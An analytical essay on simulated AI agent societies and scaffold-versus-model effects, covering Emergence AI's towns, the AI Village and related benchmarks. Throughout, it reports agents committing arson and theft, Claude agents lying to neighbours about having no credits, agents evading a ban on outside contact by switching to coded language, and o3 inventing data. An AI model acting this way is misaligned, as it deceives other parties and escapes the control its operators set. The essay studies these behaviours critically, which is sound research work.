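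The GPT-5-mini agents all died within seven days, though they hardly fought. They discussed cooperation but neglected what they needed to do to survive. Their reported violation rate was 0.4% of actions. If that rate refers to the same two crimes, the ten agents took only about 500 actions, or about seven each per day. By the same calculation, a Grok agent took about 100 a day. Two crimes from such inactive agents are weak evidence that GPT-5-mini respects rules. This passivity doesn't seem typical of OpenAI's models, since the full-size GPT-5 gave itself projects when it had no task in Szeider's study.

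In the Gemini town, crime rose steadily until the end. The agents also talked a great deal and declared more relationships than in any other town, 43 of a possible 90. Akkil and colleagues call the result "shared hallucination" because the agents kept up elaborate stories that the town's records did not support. The researchers assigned such labels themselves, and not always consistently. They labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction", although their own definition of that label requires an intact population, and a town that loses more than half its agents should count as a collapse.

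### A town that votes yes

On the first day, the Claude agents passed laws that taxed inaction, set up a system of reputation scores, and required public research claims to be testable. By the end, they had cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of those votes were in favour.

Fortune (2026) called this town the most socially stable. heise online's *Research simulation* says the votes can only mean that all the laws were sensible or that the town didn't tolerate dissent. *Claude's AI Town Voted Yes On Everything. That's Not A Good Sign* suggests that the agents were merely being polite, and Emergence AI itself mentions a "rubber-stamp dynamic".

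The voting procedure may have exaggerated the agreement, however. A proposal needed the support of seven of the ten agents. The proposer counted as one, so the sixth further vote in favour passed it automatically. On average, the agents cast 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that voting usually stopped at that point and up to three agents never voted. With nine possible voters on each of 58 proposals, 190 possible votes are missing. If every missing vote would have been a no, support would have been

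$$\frac{0.98 \times 332}{58 \times 9} \approx 62\%,$$

which is within the range the researchers consider healthy. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the figure of 98% can't exclude a sizeable silent minority.

The Gemini agents voted under the same rules and opposed proposals much more often, so the rules don't explain the difference between towns. The Claude agents probably agreed more, although their prompt included an instruction not to "simply vote 'for' everything". Agents from several developers were similarly approving when the AI Village elected its leader in January 2026.

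Testing whether the Claude agents were orderly or just agreeable would require giving them a plainly bad proposal, and the published results don't include such a test. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that in a second experiment by the same company, some agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. He doesn't say which model these agents ran on.

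### Lies in the town without crime

The Claude town had the most confirmed lies, almost all of them about money. An agent would tell one neighbour after another that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when according to the records it still had some.

These counts don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most dishonest of the four models. An agent that told the same story to five neighbours added five to the count, and the 29 suspicious actions in the Claude town came from only about six episodes. The researchers excluded 11 of the 29 because the agents had spread those false claims as a declared experiment. The Claude agents told the other 18 lies over 15 days, or 1.2 a day, while the Grok agents told four lies in four days, or one a day. The search may also have missed lies in the Gemini town, because a Gemini model conducted it.

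The finding shows how much a single measure of bad behaviour can miss. Counting only punches, thefts and fires would have made the Claude agents look blameless, even though some of them asked their neighbours for money under false pretences.

### Whether agents changed in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues compared how often agents broke the rules in the mixed town and when all agents ran on the same model. The last two columns of the table total their figures. "Expected" is the number of violations if each model had kept its usual rate.

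| Model | Rate among its own kind | Rate in the mixed town | Expected violations | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (3 agents) | 5.3% | 4.2% | about 276 | 219 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (3 agents) | 4.6% | 0.4% | about 105 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini (2 agents) | 0.4% | 0.5% | about 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2 agents) | 0.0% | 0.04% | 0 | 3 |

By this estimate, the mixed town had 237 violations, compared with about 385 expected from its mix of models alone, and most of the reduction came from Grok. These figures are uncertain, though, because the company's post reports 352 crimes for the same town, and the paper attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another.

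The paper attributes Grok's improvement to its peaceful neighbours. That is plausible, since the Grok town's crimes came in chains of retaliation, which end when a victim doesn't hit back. But Grok's roles also changed, because in the mixed town it played only the scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist. Two of the three agents in the Grok town's first fight were Anchor and Flora, and Gemini played both of those roles in the mixed town. A fair comparison would use the crime rates for Grok's three roles in the Grok town, which the paper doesn't give.

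Retellings have greatly exaggerated the Claude agents' misconduct. Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, writes that Claude agents began engaging in theft, coercion and other misconduct when they shared a town with agents run by other models. This refers to three acts by one agent, Kade, out of 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, did nothing similar.

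Emergence AI calls this "normative drift", meaning that a safe agent can pick up unsafe norms from those around it. But Kade wronged only the agent that had wronged it, and then stopped. A model that retaliates under extreme provocation would do the same without learning anything from its neighbours, and it would look peaceful in a town where nobody provoked it. Moving Kade, with its memories, into the all-Claude town would help distinguish between the two explanations, because Kade should steal there too if it had adopted new norms.

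On either explanation, testing a model alone or among copies of itself won't reveal everything it will do among other models. An agent's behaviour also depends on more than its model and the agents around it. The three Gemini agents lived in the same town, but violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions, 3.1% of Mira's and 0.6% of Anchor's. Anchor was the least violent of the three, although its role recommended physical confrontation.

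The post also suggests that mixing models may keep violence from escalating, because crime in the mixed town levelled off, but it reports that this happened when seven of the ten agents died. Mixing did not help the agents survive. If each had fared as its model did elsewhere, five would have survived (the two Claude and three Gemini agents), but only three did.

### Mira's vote and the agent that never arrived

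In the best-known story from the experiment, two Gemini agents named Mira and Flora declared each other romantic partners and set fire to public buildings. Mira later voted for its own removal, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". This almost certainly happened in the mixed town. *Claude's AI Town Voted Yes On Everything* places it in the Gemini town, where Mira and Flora also ran on Gemini, but all ten agents in that town survived.

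reamby, in *The World that deleted itself*, writes that the agent deleted itself. An agent can't do that in Emergence World, because a removal has to pass like any other proposal. Mira cast the deciding vote, but other agents had voted for the removal too.

The survivors then tried to replace the dead by proposing a new agent called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and Kade and Lovely published a letter welcoming Lux, but no such agent ever appeared. The researchers count a claim about Lux as confirmed misinformation, which seems harsh, since the town's own records gave the agents reason to believe in it. For a similar reason, the Village's agents searched for a contact list that had never existed. The mixed town's Claude agents also did much more than retaliate. Lovely, for example, wrote a statistical study of the town's aggression and helped build a brick monument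 to the dead.

### How far the results repeat

Emergence AI ran each town several times. Akkil and colleagues report that the numbers varied but the overall pattern held, and publish one representative run per town. Several runs are better than one, because a town that collapses repeatedly is unlikely to do so by chance. But the paper doesn't give the number of runs or how much they varied, so readers can't tell whether the Grok town always died in its first week or the Claude town was always free of crime. The researchers say they did not design the study to rank models and make no statistical claims about rankings.

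The paper also announces the release of logs, which would let others check the discrepancies in the counts. The project's GitHub page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, lists the data on individual actions as "coming soon", but it lists the paper that way too, so the entry may be out of date.

The company has an interest in the outcome. Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026) describes its founder's aim as building autonomous AI that people can trust, and the post concludes that future systems need formally verified safety, meaning mathematical proof that they can't do certain things. The experiment gives that idea little support, because none of the towns had such protection. It also gave agents a working arson tool, which a business would be unlikely to include in a real deployment. reamby argues more broadly that the outcomes show how the models performed in a world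 that one company built around its own ideas of stability and collapse.

Nobody outside Emergence AI appears to have repeated the experiment. The company released a second one in September 2026, with newer models and staged shocks such as phishing attacks. Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο (vid)* names Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models. The Grok town again collapsed on the fourth day, which makes the first collapse look less like an accident, although the version was new and the shocks added strain. The Claude agents were less obedient than in the first experiment. When the company banned contact with outsiders, they stopped using the word "contact" and carried on in code. Gazzetta.gr mentions no collapse in the GPT-5.5 town. If its agents survived, the deaths of the GPT-5-mini agents in the spring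 probably had more to do with that model's small size than with its developer.

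## Whether the model or the setup explains the behaviour

The Grok town collapsed within about four days in both of Emergence AI's experiments. Because the company built both towns, the collapse may be due to Grok itself or only to how Grok responds to the company's software. Most differences between models in the earlier cases have the same two possible explanations. Several research groups have tried to separate them by running the same models in different scaffolds, mostly on programming tasks. Some found that the scaffold hardly matters, and one found that it matters far more than the model.

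### What an observed difference contains

Take any behaviour that can be counted, such as the share of refunds an agent pays. A simple way to describe it is as a sum:

$$y = \mu + M + S + MS + H + e$$

μ is the average over all agents, *M* is what the model adds in any scaffold, and *S* is what the scaffold adds to any model. *MS* is the interaction, the extra effect of combining this model with this scaffold. *H* is the effect of the instance's history, and *e* is chance variation between runs. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits its scores in the same way but has no term for history. An agent's colleagues are partly setup, because someone chose them, and partly history, because the agent remembers what they told it.

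If models A and B run in the same scaffold, the difference between them is

$$y_A - y_B = (M_A - M_B) + (MS_A - MS_B) + (H_A - H_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

The scaffold's general effect *S* cancels out because both models share it. In the AI Village, the four remaining terms can't be separated, because each version normally has one instance with one memory. In Vending-Bench, every run starts with an empty memory, so history and chance average out as the number of runs grows, but the interaction between model and scaffold remains.

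| Setting | What repeats | What a difference between models still mixes together |
|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Nothing; one instance per version | Model, interaction, history, chance |
| Real shops | Nothing; model and scaffold often change together | All five terms |
| Radio stations | Nothing; one station per family | Model, interaction, history, chance |
| Vending-Bench, agents without a task | Fresh runs in one scaffold | Model, interaction |
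| Simulated towns | Several runs, one of them published | Model, interaction, neighbours |
| Studies that cross models with scaffolds | Fresh runs in several scaffolds | Nothing, for the scaffolds tested |

### A ranking that reverses

An invented example shows why the interaction matters. Two models each take the same test in two scaffolds, the second of which lets them keep notes:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
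|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Model B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 |
| Average | 65 | 82.5 | 73.75 |

Model A scores 60 and Model B scores 70 in Scaffold 1, but A scores 90 and B scores 75 in Scaffold 2. A averages 1.25 points above the overall mean of 73.75, and Scaffold 1 averages 8.75 below it, so A would score 66.25 in Scaffold 1 if the two effects simply added together. Its actual score is 6.25 points lower, and that difference is the interaction between model and scaffold. Each effect's share of the variance in the four scores is proportional to its square, which gives about 1% for the model, 65% for the scaffold and 33% for the interaction. Someone who tested only in Scaffold 1 would conclude that B is better, and more runs there would make them more confident.

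Scaffolds can make at least as much difference in practice. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best results in September 2026 as 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. In the first, the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The second, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The scaffolds therefore differ mainly in memory, which long-running agents depend on more than most agents do.

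The two best scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, but the gap is almost as large when the effort is the same:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of effort changed the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores there were already near the maximum. Anyone comparing two effort settings would reach very different conclusions in the two scaffolds.

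The same trap caught news outlets. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra's score was 62.7%. Even so, the models are 55 points apart in the same scaffold, so the model matters a great deal here too. (OpenAI had complained about the official scaffold in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings were the ones that preserve reasoning and condense the conversation.)

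### How much each part explains

To separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, researchers have to run every model in every scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks, running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold had no way to recover from errors. The improved one condensed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

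| Tasks solved | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each of the three models scored highest in one of the three scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues compared every pair of models across every pair of scaffolds, and the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons, the most possible with three scaffolds. Some of these reversals may be luck, since a gap of half a percentage point is one solved task in 200 attempts. The scaffold's effect is much clearer, as scores varied on average 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models.

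*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite with the same kind of grid, using three models, three scaffolds and 642 programming tasks. The model accounted for 2.65% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the scaffold for 0.29% and their interaction for 0.36%. The rest came from the tasks and from differences between runs. These percentages are much smaller than the other study's because they describe single attempts, not averages. To make the two studies comparable, the table shows each factor's share of the variance that the model, the scaffold and their interaction explain together. The shares are calculated from the published figures, and those for Zhang and colleagues include some chance variation.

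| | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 87.5% | 9.5% |
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% |

Differences in study design probably explain most of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and built scaffolds that ranged from crude to elaborate. Dan and colleagues used three finished, working scaffolds, and one of their models, Inkling, was clearly weaker than the others. The share of variance attributed to the model or the scaffold therefore depends on how much the chosen models and scaffolds differ, and neither study has found the share for AI agents in general.

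When models are compared within one scaffold, as in the Village or Vending-Bench, the ranking is more likely to hold in other scaffolds if the interaction between model and scaffold is small relative to the model's own effect. In the first study the interaction is about three times as large as the model's effect, so the best model depends on the scaffold. In the second it is about a seventh as large, and the weakest model comes last in every scaffold. Large differences between models should therefore hold across scaffolds more often than small ones. The gaps of a few hundred dollars between neighbours on the Vending-Bench leaderboard may not hold in another scaffold, even if more runs confirmed them in the current one.

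Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined 22 existing benchmarks to see how well a ranking would hold up. Their reliability measure runs from 0 to 1. For combinations of a model and a scaffold, it lay between 0.94 and 0.99 on the nine benchmarks from one large leaderboard. For the models alone it was only 0.15 to 0.84. Leaving out some smaller terms, the reliability of a model ranking is

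$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n_i + \sigma_{MS}^2/n_s},$$

where the σ² terms are the variances due to the model, to how models differ from task to task, and to how they differ from scaffold to scaffold. The benchmark has *n<sub>i</sub>* tasks and *n<sub>s</sub>* scaffolds. More tasks shrink the middle term but leave the last one alone. If models and their interaction with scaffolds vary equally, one scaffold can never give a reliability above 0.5, whereas four scaffolds can reach 0.8. In the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues studied, even infinitely many tasks would have added at most 0.10.

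### From scores to conduct

These results are mostly about how often agents succeed, whereas the earlier cases are about how agents behave. Either can change without the other. For example, a scaffold can make an agent more successful without changing its habits.

Some habits follow the model across scaffolds. Dan and colleagues found that Inkling spent 42–51% of its time reading and searching in all three scaffolds, while GLM-5.3 spent 30–58% on testing and similar checks. The scaffold still mattered, since Kimi K3 used twice as much text per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that, in a single generic scaffold, GPT-5.5 changed files mostly through small Python programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 rarely did this and preferred the scaffold's own editing command.

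Such habits are distinctive enough to identify a model. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified which of 24 models was acting from its actions alone, with 91–99% accuracy depending on the scaffold. However, they built separate reference profiles for each scaffold, so their result shows only that models behave differently from one another within a given scaffold. The interaction between model and scaffold could produce those differences by itself. The paper also cites earlier work in which the same model behaved quite differently in different scaffolds.

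Whether the model or the scaffold explains the behaviour probably depends on how tightly the scaffold directs the agent. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that the scaffold drives behaviour when it is constrained, and the model does when the scaffold is open-ended. The Village and the vending simulations leave nearly every step to the model, so models should have more room to differ there than in many programming tests.

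Tests of social behaviour have produced some of the largest interactions between model and scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put safety questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, in more than 60,000 scored evaluations. Scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variation. But one of them, which splits a question among several workers and combines their answers, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting flattery by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The scaffold's average effect on these two models is a one-point increase, which hides both changes. Similarly, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a scaffold that raised a Claude model's score for verification support from 0.42 to 2.00 and left GPT-4o's unchanged at 0.33.

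These figures come from single questions, not months of work, so they can't be applied to running a shop. But they make it risky to infer from Claudius's discounts that the same Claude version would give in to customers in every scaffold.

### What history can do

Two copies of one model in the same scaffold can also come to behave differently. Suppose an agent has two notes in its memory, one in which it blamed a failed click on the software and one in which it blamed itself. At each new failure, it chooses one of these explanations with a probability equal to that explanation's share of the notes, then records its choice in a new note. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Each explanation's share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Two copies that started with the same two notes would end up more than 50 percentage points apart a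 quarter of the time.

A model's initial leaning can still determine the outcome if it is strong. If every copy started with nine notes against the software and one against itself, 511 of 512 copies would end up blaming the software more often than not. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro would develop the same belief that its computer is broken. In these terms, she is asking whether Gemini's starting ratio was closer to 1:1 or 9:1, which a single instance can't show.

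*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of agents diverging from one another. The study ran six agents for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. The agents had no assigned task, but every call to the model used up part of a budget, and an agent that used it all up would count as dead. Each agent could rewrite the files describing its identity, which the scaffold added to its prompt whenever it woke.

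To measure how distinct the agents were, Masumori and colleagues converted their texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the content is similar. They then computed a silhouette score. For a single text it is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where *a* is the average distance to the same agent's other texts and *b* the average distance to those of the most similar other agent. A score near 0 means that the agents' texts are mixed together, and a score near 1 means that each agent's texts form a separate cluster. For texts that the agents wrote without being addressed, the score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting point.

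The six agents ran on four different models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If the models' traits alone had shaped what the agents wrote about, the agents should have been distinguishable from the beginning. They were not, so something that built up over time must have contributed, and their memories are the obvious candidate.

The models aren't the only possible explanation, because the researchers also changed the scaffold. In late April they removed the instruction "You have no independent goals" and a habit of staying silent when idle. The agents then started many more activities on their own, which may have made differences between the models easier to see. Comparing two agents on the same model avoids this problem. sami and uro both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. sami wrote essays, collected twenty of them in a book and sold one copy for $5, while uro composed more than a thousand pieces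 of music. If the two started alike, only history and chance can explain why one became a writer and the other a composer. But this is one pair, and the published score doesn't separate same-model pairs from the rest.

Single events also changed how the agents behaved later. An agent called liv ran a command using a password-like key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. After this and similar incidents, the agents began recording how far they trusted each contact. They would have been more suspicious of a visitor in June than in April.

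A controlled experiment suggests that an agent's history matters less on routine work. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) inserted parts of earlier runs into an agent's conversation before it began a scientific task. In well-defined workflows, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results, while steps from failed runs made little difference. In chemical analysis and other tasks where the agent had to test hypotheses, it needed almost the whole successful run to improve. These tasks had correct answers that could help an agent recover from a bad start, whereas an agent building an audience or writing its own identity has less to correct it.

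### Other sources of apparent character

Some differences have technical causes. *The AI Village in Numbers* ranks GPT-4.1 as the most talkative agent apart from o4-mini, which was there for two hours. Tekofsky attributes the ranking mostly to how fast each developer's servers responded and to the scaffolding. An agent that gets twice as many turns per hour can post twice as many messages, even if it is no more likely to post on any given turn.

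The Village also makes most agents work by clicking on a screen. Tekofsky points out that an agent that struggles with Gmail's buttons might send email easily through a direct software connection. This matters especially for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose worst episodes began with misclicks. In a text-only scaffold it might not have despaired, and observers might have called it calm. The model may have a real tendency to despair that appears only when it has to use a screen.

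Observers also often read only a summary of an agent's reasoning. If some developers' summaries leave out more than others', comparisons between model families will partly reflect that difference.

Models also differ in ability, as they did in the simulated towns, and a weak model's failures are easy to mistake for temperament. Ríos-García and colleagues likewise tested GPT-4o from 2024 alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. They attribute 41.4% of the explained variance to the models' reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold, but the difference between models this unequal would outweigh other factors in almost any comparison, and the two scaffolds were fairly similar. A single version can also be run at different settings, and Hardy and colleagues count GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort as different models.

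Long records are also harder to interpret when the model changes partway through. Luna's shop and the radio stations kept their names and some of their history when their models changed. A habit that persists after such a change may come from the new model or from notes the old one left. None of these cases included an otherwise identical agent that kept the old model for comparison.

Interacting with other agents can hide differences between agents as well as create them. In OpenLife, the agents' chat messages remained hard to tell apart even when their independent writing had become distinct. Masumori and colleagues conclude that the agents adopted a common tone in conversation. A Village spectator who reads mainly the chat could therefore underestimate how different the agents are. A spectator who sees a false belief spread could also blame the wrong agent for it.

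Finally, people remember the most dramatic episodes. Tekofsky counted positive and negative words in 24 weeks of Village messages and found that less than 6% of every agent's language was negative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's language was barely more negative than o3's and less negative than that of Claude Opus 4.1, which nobody has described as despairing. Gemini's negativity did peak around 15 July 2025, at the end of the merchandise competition. The count is good evidence against calling Gemini gloomy in general, but weak evidence against the distress episodes, because an average over months dilutes two bad weeks and a word count can miss despair that an agent expresses as a technical bug report.

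### Traits that turn up again

Some traits kept reappearing across these cases even though scaffolds, histories and colleagues varied. This is a reasonable argument that the model's character explains them, but traits can recur by chance surprisingly often. Suppose there were four model families, eight possible traits and five settings, and each family had a 25% chance of showing each trait in each setting. A given family would then show a given trait in at least two settings 37% of the time. With 32 combinations of family and trait, about twelve would recur by chance alone.

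The evidence that a trait belongs to the model is stronger if the trait was identified in one setting and then found in fresh instances elsewhere, at a higher rate than in other models. Gemini's distress comes closest to meeting this standard. It also appeared in Soligo and colleagues' controlled test, where there was no long memory to sustain it, so one unlucky instance can't explain it. The test doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would again come to believe in a hostile adversary, a belief that also took months of notes to develop.

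o3's invented data passes half of this test. The habit appeared when Tekofsky started o3 with an empty memory, so the old instance's history can't have caused it. But she used the Village's kind of setup, so the habit could still depend on the scaffold. The GPT-5 and o3 agents that gave themselves projects in Szeider's study also had fresh memories and a different scaffold, although GPT-5.6's long waits in the Village show that the tendency doesn't extend to every OpenAI version.

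The evidence that Claude models are generally generous to customers is weaker. Claude was generous in several shops, but Andon Labs set up all of them, and later Claude versions withheld refunds in the company's simulations. The change of model, the switch from real to simulated customers, or the instruction to win could each explain the reversal.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

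A reasonable design would run six fresh instances of each combination of three models and three scaffolds, giving all 54 agents the same goal and budget. The scaffolds should differ in ways that plausibly matter, such as how they store memories and whether the agent clicks or types. To measure how other agents affect an agent's behaviour, researchers would repeat the experiment with agents in mixed groups.

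Six instances may sound like a lot, but three would be too few for a simple yes-or-no trait. If all three instances of one model had distress episodes and no instance of another did, Fisher's exact test would still give

$$p = \frac{2}{\binom{6}{3}} = 10\%.$$

With four instances each, the same perfect split would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and with six, about 0.2%. Real results will be less clear-cut, so the extra instances are needed. The 54 solo runs would cost about $25,000 at the prices Andon Labs quotes for a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, if all three scaffolds used similar amounts of text.

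Halfway through, the researchers would swap some memory files. One group of agents would keep their own, a second would get a file from another instance of the same model, and a third would get one from a different model. If a Claude agent given Gemini's notes about broken software starts to distrust its computer, that would mean the habit comes from the file. If it soon corrects the notes, and a Gemini agent given Claude's notes starts complaining anyway, the habit comes from the model. The second group is a control, because any unfamiliar file might change how an agent behaves. Szeider's exchange of histories was a small version of this, but it measured only how the models rated their own experience.

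Judges should not know which model produced the records they read. Removing names won't be enough, since Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a model's actions can identify it. Researchers could ask the judges to guess the model after each extract. Guesses better than chance would show that the blinding had failed. Where possible, researchers should count things such as refunds owed and paid, which takes less judgement than assessing tone.

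Researchers should also write down the measures and the rules for scoring them before the first run. Gringras did so, and found that a simple keyword rule for spotting refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. Tekofsky gives a simpler example of how a finding can mislead. OpenAI's models led on three measures of style in the Village, but half of the agents were OpenAI's, so this would happen by chance one time in eight.

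A much smaller experiment would answer Tekofsky's question about Gemini, if Google still offers the 2.5 Pro version. Six instances would start with empty memories and each spend two weeks running the same merchandise shop, three by clicking and three by typing commands.
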